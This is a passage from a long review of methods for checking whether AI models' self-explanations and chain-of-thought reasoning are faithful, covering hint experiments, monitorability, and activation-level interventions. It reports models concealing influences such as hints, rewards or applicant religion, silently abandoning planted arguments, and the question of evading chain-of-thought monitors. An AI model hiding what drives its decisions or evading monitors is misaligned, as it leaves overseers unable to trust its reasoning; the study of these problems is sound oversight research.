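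Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses for people to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an autoencoder this way, including the Russian replies and the arithmetic problem with the rigged tool. Karvonen's team described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Whoever wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, if a model can guess the cause from a description of the behaviour, an autoencoder adds little by suggesting the same cause.

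There are two reasons not to generalise too far from the negative result. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours they tested were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. Their test is also a proxy, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit instead of predicting the result. They excluded methods that alter activations because those would come close to running the experiment.

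The proxy matters because people use these tools where no clean edit exists, and the claims they make there often imply a counterfactual. For example, Anthropic's safety reports include the claim that a model viewed its workaround for a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it viewed the workaround as illegitimate. If a tool adds nothing when we can test such counterfactuals, we have little reason to trust it on the rest.

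### Teaching a model to predict its own changes

Thousands of experiments with known results can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained each of two Qwen models to read one of its own transcripts and answer yes or no to a claim about an edit. On investigations kept out of training, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts but hadn't written them.

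The training carried over to planted hints, although it had not included any. In one test, a user asked for a moral verdict and gave an opinion, and the researchers asked the model whether removing the opinion would change its verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82 percent of the cases where the verdict would have changed and 9 percent of those where it wouldn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved at ranking the cases but still answered yes in only 11 percent of those where the verdict would have changed.

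Accuracy alone doesn't show self-knowledge, as with the model that correctly calls itself cautious. To test for self-knowledge, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. Its method adds a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the model and answers questions about the model's behaviour. Part of the training follows CHIVE and rewards accurate predictions about edited prompts. On five tests of problems such as flattery and cheating on coding tasks, the observer averaged 0.907 AUROC, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading transcripts. Two larger outside models, trained on the same data as the observer, scored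 0.684 and 0.647.

This is evidence that the observer used information inside the model. But the trained outsiders did worse than an outside model without that training, so part of the gap may come from training that suited them badly. The edited prompts also did not produce the best result. They were part of a stage that taught the observer to reason before answering, and its score with reasoning rose from 0.719 to 0.823, still below its score without reasoning.

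### Why self-explanations can still be useful

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might leave, and asked for a yes-or-no decision with an explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In most of the datasets, the second case was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features.

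The measure is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. Gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent across the 18 models, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

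These are averages, and in 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures and didn't mention gender. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

The two studies' results differ partly because one gave predictors the model's own explanations and the other gave them readings of its activations. But Karvonen and colleagues also tried the untrained Qwen models' own explanations on their claims and found no benefit. Training the models to write better explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident details that were often wrong.

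The difference between the tasks matters more. A decision about a patient depends on a short list of features, so an explanation that identifies which ones mattered will be relevant to most similar patients. CHIVE looks for surprising behaviour in long, untidy prompts with many possible causes, so an explanation may not mention the cause that the edit changes.

The studies also used different predictors. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger judge's by about 15, because the stronger judge already predicted well without them. Karvonen and colleagues used a very capable predictor, so explanations had less room to improve its accuracy.

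Some of the benefit in the positive study also depended little on which model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from a range of about 30–36 percent to 28–33 percent. The small advantage of a model's own explanations suggests some self-knowledge, though Mayne and colleagues note that models may have learned facts about themselves in training rather than examined their own reasoning.

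Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, show that general knowledge can be mistaken for knowledge of a particular model. They asked a language model to explain a classifier that predicted reoffending, without letting it query the classifier. Its explanations scored 0.78 at predicting how the classifier would respond to edits, where chance is 0.5. When they retrained the classifier without the number of prior crimes, its most important feature, the score fell to 0.54, because the explanations described what anyone would expect such a classifier to do.

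So a model's explanation can help a reader predict its ordinary decisions but fail to identify what caused a surprising one. An auditor usually needs to know the cause of the surprising decision.

### Edits that change too much or too little

The checks so far compare explanations with the measured effect of an edit, but the edit may not match the claim. MIT CSAIL's *When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they're lying?* describes a method that changes one concept at a time, such as a job candidate's gender, and compares the effects with the model's explanation. The method can underestimate a concept's effect when other parts of the text carry the same information.

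Suppose we change "Mary" to "Mark" in an application that also mentions a women's football team. If the rating stays the same, the model may have ignored gender or inferred it from the team. If we also delete the team and the rating falls, the drop may be due to gender or sport. The second edit is confounded, meaning it changes more than one thing that could explain the result.

Karvonen and colleagues had a language model flag confounded edits, which removed about 10 percent of the claims. They also had an agent redo each edit from its description, and dropped roughly another 10 percent of the claims because the results didn't match. Some behaviour changes with almost any rewording. For example, a story's heroine may be named Sarah under one version of a prompt and Anna under another, and the edit will appear to have caused the new name regardless of what it changed in the prompt.

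### Two causes, each sufficient

A clean edit can miss a cause completely. Imagine a chatbot whose system prompt tells it to reply in French, and a user who writes in French. Either would be enough, and the rates might look like this:

| Prompt contains | Replies in French |
|---|---|
| The instruction and a French question | 99% |
| The instruction only | 97% |
| A French question only | 96% |
| Neither | 1% |

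Translating the question into English lowers the rate by 2 points, and deleting the instruction lowers it by 3. By CHIVE's thresholds, the claim that either edit changes the behaviour is false, which is correct for each edit on its own. But removing both features lowers the rate by 98 points, so the single-edit results don't show that neither feature caused the French reply.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. For components inside a network, Mueller recommends adding a suspected cause where it is absent, as well as removing it where it is present. This also works for prompts. When the prompt has neither feature, adding only the instruction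 raises the rate of French replies by 96 points, and adding only the French question raises it by 95.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies both tests to a vehicle that crashes among obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. The vehicle therefore still crashes if only obstacle 3 is removed, even though obstacle 3 belongs to a sufficient set. In general, one has to test combinations, and their number grows quickly. A prompt with ten candidate features has 1,023 possible combinations to delete, and testing them all would take more than 30,000 runs at 30 responses each.

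Gemma's mistake had the reverse structure. Renaming only max lowered the error rate by about 70 points, and renaming only min lowered it by about 80. These drops add up to about 150 points, but renaming both lowered the rate by only 83. The mistake needed both names, so it can't be divided into a share caused by each.

In a harder case, one sufficient cause stops another from operating. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who has bad credit and applies for a loan. The lender rejects her because she is a woman and never runs the credit check. If we change her gender, the lender runs the check and rejects her for her credit. If we improve her credit, the lender still rejects her for her gender. Neither edit changes the outcome, as in the French example, yet only her gender affected the decision. To show this, we would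 have to change her gender while preventing the credit check from rejecting her, which requires access to a step inside the process.

### The same behaviour by different routes

Two systems can also make the same choice for different reasons. Kim and colleagues trained several systems to play a video game with different goals, and showed two of them choosing the same action in the same situation under different rules. Editing the situation can tell such systems apart, but only if their rules lead to different actions after the edit. The researchers' method breaks a draft explanation into claims and tests each one by editing the situation. Predictions drawn from the resulting explanations were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the best alternative.

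One of CHIVE's investigations shows how much conclusions about a cause depend on which edits someone tries. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first on the list, in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show was a hit. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in 4 of 30 responses, about what random choice would give. Position clearly mattered, but Qwen might always take the first show, or it might go down the list and stop at the first one that suits a story. Both rules fit these results, and putting an unsuitable show first would help to distinguish them.

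Some claims can't be checked by any edit to the prompt. CHIVE's explanation of Gemma's mistake was that the names max and min had overridden the model's correct arithmetic. Gemma wrote out the steps correctly before it misstated the range. It may have worked out the right range internally and then discarded it, or it may have copied the steps from the code, never combined them, and taken the range from the names. Either way, it would make the mistake with the original names and not with a and b.

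Two programs can sort lists by different procedures and return the same result for every list. Similarly, both accounts of Gemma's mistake could predict the same answer to every possible prompt. The experiments establish that the names caused the error, but they don't show which account is correct. To find out whether Gemma ever computed the right range, someone would have to examine or change its activations.

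## Which claims in a written chain of thought can be tested?

Researchers can edit a model's chain of thought as well as its prompt. The model generates this reasoning before its answer and takes it as input when answering, so the reasoning may help produce the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. People make four claims about such reasoning, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
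|---|---|
| The reasoning mentions a factor that mattered | Remove the factor from the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and look for the factor in the reasoning |
| The answer depends on the written reasoning | Keep the prompt, edit the reasoning, and see whether the answer changes |
| The model could not do the task without writing | Make it answer at once |
| The reasoning leaves out nothing relevant | No complete test |

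### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test the claim about mentioning with an experiment like the one with the expert's hint.

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Pick a wrong option, add a hint in its favour and ask again.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases admits the hint's influence.

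The result is a rate:

admission rate = (switches where the reasoning admits the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option).

A test of this kind by Turpin and colleagues (2023) drew wide attention to the problem. In one of their cues, which *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reproduces, the user suggests an answer and asks what the model thinks. Models followed such cues and gave other reasons for their answers.

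Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned using the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. When reinforcement learning trained models to exploit hints more often, their written reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

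Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions with the same six types of hint and found 10,276 switches. Admission rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied by type of hint. Models admitted using an answer key obtained without authorisation in 79.4 percent of cases, but admitted following a claim about their own earlier answer in only 35.5 percent.

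DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, almost double its earlier rate. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a changed version of the model and a broader definition of admission could explain the difference. The definition does affect the rate. For a hint that cited a Stanford professor, a method that began with a keyword search found admissions in 97.3 percent of cases, while a judge assessing whether the reasoning relied on the hint found them in 53.9 percent. The rates can differ because a chain of thought may mention the professor without indicating that the model is deferring to the professor's opinion.

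Young ran each question once with each hint and once without, so some answers may have switched by chance, in which case the hint had no influence to disclose. The study also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user would see. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains and 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

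Models that act as agents can also be influenced by text outside the user's message, in emails, notes and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*). They put evidence of the user's politics either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The evidence was either a summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's politics. They then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to those politics, which is a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned them.

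All 15 models stated this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between the two sources. All 15 also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. However, only 43 to 58 percent of the answers followed the preference, depending on the condition. With two sides to choose from, some of those answers probably matched it by chance, so a model that didn't state the decision wasn't always leaving something out.

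### Training models to admit influences

The admission rate ignores false confessions, because it counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer. A model that always claimed to have followed the hint would score 100 percent. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, therefore use a measure that penalises both mistakes:

G-mean = √(share of real influences detected × share of non-influences correctly cleared).

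One training method gives a second model, the simulator, a question with a hint, along with the first model's reasoning and answer. The simulator predicts how the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence, and training favours rewrites that lead to a correct prediction. The method aims to make the model report its reliance on hints, but the model may still rely on them.

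In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B answered no without citing her opinion as a reason. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no.

With planted hints, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. On one set, about logical entailment, the simulator's detection of real influences rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. Hase and Potts also tried the method on ordinary related questions, such as ones made by changing "most" to "least", and the main reported gain was 2 points. On two of the four sets, the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning, and there was no improvement on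 a general knowledge benchmark.

Karvonen and colleagues infer that success with hints may overstate general performance, because the paper's abstract reports a gain of 35 points for hints and 2 points for general questions. These gains are on different scales, so they do not show that one was seventeen times the other. The experiments with hints report the G-mean, while those with general questions report accuracy. If hints changed 35 percent of the answers, a monitor that never reported any influence would be 65 percent accurate but have a G-mean of 0.

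The conclusion still holds, because Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two settings. The training carried over unevenly even among hints. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 34 to 72 percent for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 percent for hints against one, such as a note marking it as incorrect.

Experiments with planted hints show that a chain of thought can omit an influence, but they do not measure how often models omit the influences that matter in practice. An explicit hint is easy to identify and describe, so models may mention it more often than a vague influence. A hint also supplies the answer, so the model has little need to reason, and its chain of thought may be less informative than on a hard problem.

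### Editing the reasoning itself

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning. They collected 100 chains of thought per question from a model with 175 billion parameters, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They then cut the chains short, inserted a mistake, paraphrased them, or replaced them with rows of dots.

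In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2 percent. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in the written reasoning. The model continued from the false figure, got 6 percent, and chose 4.67 percent, the closest option below 6, which shows that its answer depended on the written step.

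That problem came from a set of algebra questions on which the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. On the easiest set, the model was right 96 percent of the time with or without reasoning, so it could write a sensible argument for an answer it would have given anyway.

The other two edits tested whether the benefit came from something other than the meaning of the words. Rows of dots gave the model extra tokens to compute with but did not raise its accuracy. Paraphrasing the chain barely lowered accuracy, so a code hidden in the wording was unlikely to explain the benefit. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate access to the model's real reasoning. Their tests could rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness but could not confirm that a chain was faithful.

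*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) is a larger test of this type, with 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers inserted this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They kept only cases in which the argument contradicted the model's original conclusion.

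To pass, a model has to meet three conditions:

- Its original reasoning and answer agree, or it explains any change of position.
- The same is true after the insertion.
- The insertion changes the conclusion of its new reasoning, or its answer.

Across 12 open models, 49.7 percent of cases failed. Qwen3-32B passed 73.3 percent of the time and Magistral-Small 26.1 percent. Pass rates were lowest for code (24.2 percent) and mathematics (28.1 percent) and highest for law (70.2 percent). Most failures broke the second condition, often because the model abandoned the flawed argument without identifying the flaw. In two model families, versions trained with both supervised training and reinforcement learning had lower pass rates than versions with supervised training alone (46.3 versus 60.1 percent in one family and 50.9 versus 61.4 percent in the other).

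Silent correction is a problem for anyone reading the chain, because the text supports one answer and the model gives another. But the overall failure rate of 49.7 percent is harder to interpret. The benchmark's formula counts it as a failure when a model identifies the planted error, explains it and returns to its original answer, because neither the conclusion nor the answer has changed. Yet the model plainly responded to the text. A model that follows the bad argument to a wrong answer passes. The failure rate therefore doesn't estimate how often models' own chains of thought mislead readers.

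### Influences that act through the text without appearing in it

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that tests with hints count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since a chain could omit the hint and still describe part of what happened. They took chains that didn't mention the hint from three small models and tested whether those chains affected the answers. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in over 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent in one. They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the written reasoning, and found that some did even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

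Another of their arguments is weaker. They sampled many chains for each question and asked how often at least one would admit the hint. With 16 attempts, this reached almost 90 percent for Gemma-3-4B and the professor's hint, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. But if each chain independently had a 13 percent chance of admitting the hint, the chance of at least one admission in 16 would be

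1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

Someone reading a single chain would miss a hint's influence 87 percent of the time. Extra attempts hardly helped for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

Whether a chain of thought is incomplete or unfaithful matters for judging the method, but in either case an auditor can't tell from the chain whether the hint mattered. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an influence could go unmentioned. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one, treating the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern. It approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts, and it didn't cite religion in either response.

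A single pair could differ by chance, but over 2,500 applications the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of cases. If religion affects which argument the model writes, and that argument affects the decision, the chain will pass a test of whether the decision depends on the chain, even though it omits a cause of the decision.

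### Why "nothing was left out" has no complete test

Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion with an automated search for unmentioned factors. A language model read 30 applications and proposed features that might affect the decision. For each feature, the system wrote two versions of many applications, one with more of the feature and one with less, and compared the decisions. It reported features that had a statistically significant effect but were cited in the reasoning in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

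Across loans, hiring and university admissions, the search recovered effects of gender and race that people had already found by hand. It also found new effects, such as QwQ-32B favouring Spanish-speaking job candidates by 4 percentage points, although the job description mentioned no language. To check the method, the researchers told a model to apply certain preferences secretly, and the system detected 34 of the 40 preferences.

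One discovery of this kind disproves the claim that the reasoning left out nothing relevant, but negative results can't prove the claim, because the system tests only proposed features. A longer list covers more features but makes each test less sensitive. To limit false alarms, Arcuschin and colleagues divide their 5 percent significance threshold by the number of features, so with 100 features the threshold for each is 0.05 percent. Detecting small effects then requires more data, and detecting features that act only in combination requires testing the combinations.

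Researchers also have not agreed on what a complete account would contain. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that reporting every influence in full would mean transcribing the network's whole computation. They ask only for the key factors, and admit that nobody has defined precisely which factors are key.

Alternatively, a model can read the chain and grade it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instructs the grader to judge whether the chain contains all the reasoning the model being graded needed to produce its answer. A grader can spot a missing step. But the loan explanations could earn full marks, since each gives a reason that leads to its decision. The grade therefore measures plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished from faithfulness.

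### When a task needs written reasoning

A chain of thought may be enough for oversight even if it is incomplete. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can compute before it produces a token. For a longer calculation or plan, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a harmful plan needed that much reasoning, some of the reasoning would have to appear in the text, where a monitor could find it.

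According to Bürger and colleagues, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) attributes the earlier failures to tasks that models could do without writing out their reasoning, so the chain of thought only justified an answer already reached. In the paper's experiments, the task required the chain of thought, and monitoring worked almost perfectly.

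*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) does not require a chain of thought to be completely faithful. The chain can include irrelevant passages and omit reasoning on harmless tasks, as long as dangerous reasoning has to appear in a readable form. The approach fails if a model does the dangerous reasoning without writing it down, or writes it in a code.

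In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent cheated, which steps it took or what influenced it. An experimenter who knows the true answer can score the monitor's predictions, even if the chain of thought is incomplete.

Bürger and colleagues then tested whether a necessary chain reveals what influenced the answer. They gave Qwen3-8B the records of thyroid patients, with 22 attributes each, and asked it to choose among ten conditions. To find cases that required writing, they made the model answer at once and kept those in which it gave the correct diagnosis less than 1 percent of the time. Next they removed one attribute from the record and compared 1,000 or more chains with and without it. The share of correct answers that the attribute must have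 influenced is at least

R = (P(correct with attribute) − P(correct without it)) / P(correct with attribute).

If the model is right 50 percent of the time with the attribute and 40 percent without it, R is 20 percent. The calculation assumes that adding the attribute doesn't make the model more likely to reach the answer by other routes. Since it uses only rates, it can't show which individual answers the attribute influenced.

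On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its chain of thought, though the task needed written reasoning. It might have worked through the laboratory values in writing and then taken the patient's sex into account separately when it answered.

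To test this, the researchers added the attribute to the prompt while keeping fixed the chain that the model had written without it. At the point where the model settled on its answer, the addition had about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came through the writing of the chain, as religion's influence may have in the loan decisions.

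The tasks were harmless, and the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters. Still, the result shows that a task can require written reasoning without requiring the model to write about everything that influences it. Bürger and colleagues think Emmons's team probably succeeded because it monitored a property that itself required many consecutive steps of reasoning. They expect monitoring to work in such cases but have not tested this.

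Even then, a model that fails when it has to answer at once may have needed the extra tokens rather than those particular words. Lanham and colleagues separated the two possibilities for their model by replacing its reasoning with rows of dots, but Bürger and colleagues warn that a model might reason about one thing while writing about another. A more capable model also may not need to write out its reasoning for a task that requires a weaker model to do so. On seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a 175-billion-parameter model less often than those of a 13-billion-parameter model, so developers need to repeat the test for each new model.

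## Can we check a claim about the computation inside the network?

Editing a prompt showed that the parameter names max and min caused Gemma's mistake about the range of a function, but not whether Gemma had computed the right range and discarded it or had never computed it. Anyone who has a model's weights can also change an activation partway through a run. This is still a counterfactual test, so its result provides ground truth for whether a particular internal state affects the answer. A claim about what that state represents is harder to check.

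### Three ways to change an activation

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or the output it gave on an unrelated input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. The result can depend on the replacement, because the rest of the network may never normally receive an output of all zeros. A behaviour can also survive ablation because another component takes over, just as either the instruction or the French question was enough to produce a reply in French.

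Steering adds a vector to an activation, which pushes it in a chosen direction without erasing what was there.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a normal prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a changed prompt that lacks the information of interest.
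3. Repeat one of those runs, replacing a single activation with the one from the other run.

Copying an activation from the changed run into the normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour, while copying the original activation into the changed run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Patching could help with the question about Gemma. Suppose Gemma reads the function with the names max and min and the numbers 20 and 2, and wrongly gives the range as 2 to 19. (The right answer is 2 to 21.) In a second run the names are a and b, the numbers are 10 and 5, and Gemma correctly answers 5 to 14. We copy one activation from the first run into the second. The new answer depends on what the activation held:

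| The copied activation holds | Answer after copying |
|---|---|
| The right range | 2 to 21 |
| The wrong range | 2 to 19 |
| Only the first number, 20 | 5 to 24 |
| Nothing that the answer depends on | 5 to 14 |

An answer of 2 to 21 would suggest that Gemma had the right range at some point during the run in which it gave the wrong one. But the activation might instead hold the two numbers 20 and 2, with later layers doing the arithmetic. We could test this by copying the activation into a run where the function subtracts the second number. The answer should still be 2 to 21 if the activation holds the range, but −2 to 17 if it holds the two numbers.

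A successful patch therefore shows that the activation influences the output. The label we give the activation is a separate claim, and a different label can remain plausible until someone finds a swap for which the two labels imply different answers.

### Testing a whole algorithm

*Causal abstraction* extends this reasoning from a single label to a complete algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start with a proposed algorithm and a map that assigns each of its variables to a group of activations in the network. They then set a variable in the algorithm, and the matching activations in the network, to the values they would have on a different input. If the algorithm and the network always give the same answer after these changes, the algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network under that map.

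Geiger and his co-workers use the example of a task with four shapes. The answer is True if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. They built a small network by hand so that four of its neurons would record whether the first pair matches.

In the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. In a second input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair does not match. If we copy that fact into the algorithm's run on the first input, neither pair matches and the answer becomes True. Copying the values of the four neurons from the network's run on the second input into its run on the first should also change the network's answer to True.

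*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps on which they agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[network(b, s) = algorithm(b, s)].

Here b is the input being processed, s is the input we copy from, and the sum runs over n pairs of inputs. The term in brackets is 1 if the two answers agree after the swap and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone claims instead that the four neurons record the first shape. An algorithm that stores the first shape and compares it later gets every ordinary input right, so no prompt could distinguish it from the original proposal. The swap above doesn't distinguish them either, since both predict True. But if the second input begins with two squares, the original proposal predicts False, because one matching pair replaces another. The new proposal predicts True, because replacing only the first shape puts a square next to a triangle. With three possible shapes,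 there are 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of inputs. The original proposal agrees with the network on all the pairs, for an IIA of 1, while the new one agrees on 3,645, for an IIA of about 0.56.

In a network that learned the task by training, a variable is usually spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers then use distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations that gives each variable its own directions. The search adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The mapping from variables to directions is therefore also learned, and researchers now disagree mainly about how much freedom that training should have.

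### Steering with an edited description

A researcher can also use a natural language autoencoder to choose an intervention. Its reconstructor turns text into an activation, so the researcher can edit the description and see what changes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with a man seeing a carrot and having to "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that line, the autoencoder's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, and computed

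Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description),

where AR is the reconstructor. They added this vector to the activation at the line break, at various strengths. When it was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

Only about half of the attempts worked, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A more direct intervention replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently changed the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

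The experiment tests only the words the researchers changed. The rest of the description went into both reconstructions, so its effect should largely cancel out. The unchanged text included quotations from verses that aren't in the prompt, and the successful steering is no evidence for them.

The evidence for even the claim about the rabbit is only moderate. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have made the model more likely to write that word even if there was no plan for the edit to change.

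The second experiment avoids this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it in the user message for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without the system prompt, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the autoencoder's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of a single token in the system prompt, averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect, and every answer was still a number.

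This is stronger evidence because the change from "reward" to "penalty" did not contain the new answer, an odd number, so the vector must have altered something the model used in choosing. That could be its representation of which numbers earn a reward, as the researchers conclude. The vector might also have made the model more obedient to the user in general, which would produce odd numbers too. Asking for any whole number would help separate the two explanations, because the model should avoid even numbers only if it represents them as penalised.

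The underlying behaviour is also fragile. The size of the reward, other small details of the prompt, and tiny numerical differences in how the computer ran the model all changed how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the result does not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the behaviour or the steering that builds on it.

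### Networks with a known algorithm

These methods are easier to judge on a network whose algorithm we already know. *Tracr* (2023) makes this possible with a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. If a method yields a different algorithm from the one in the program, the researcher knows that something is wrong. Researchers can also replace part of an ordinary network with a compiled part to test whether they understood what the original part did.

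Compiled networks are inefficient and unrealistic, and the compiler can express only some programs. Its developers think nobody is ever likely to compile a full language model with it. *InterpBench* (2024) instead trains networks until swaps inside them have the effects expected from a chosen algorithm. These networks are closer to ordinary ones, but their training still pushes them towards a tidy structure that ordinary training may not produce. If researchers train a network in the usual way, they can't be certain which algorithm it learned.

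A method that fails on these networks is therefore hard to trust on a language model, but one that works on them may still fail there. Unlike any test of an ordinary network, the known program also shows which algorithm the designers put in, even when several algorithms would pass the same tests.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Several algorithms often pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accepts either case.

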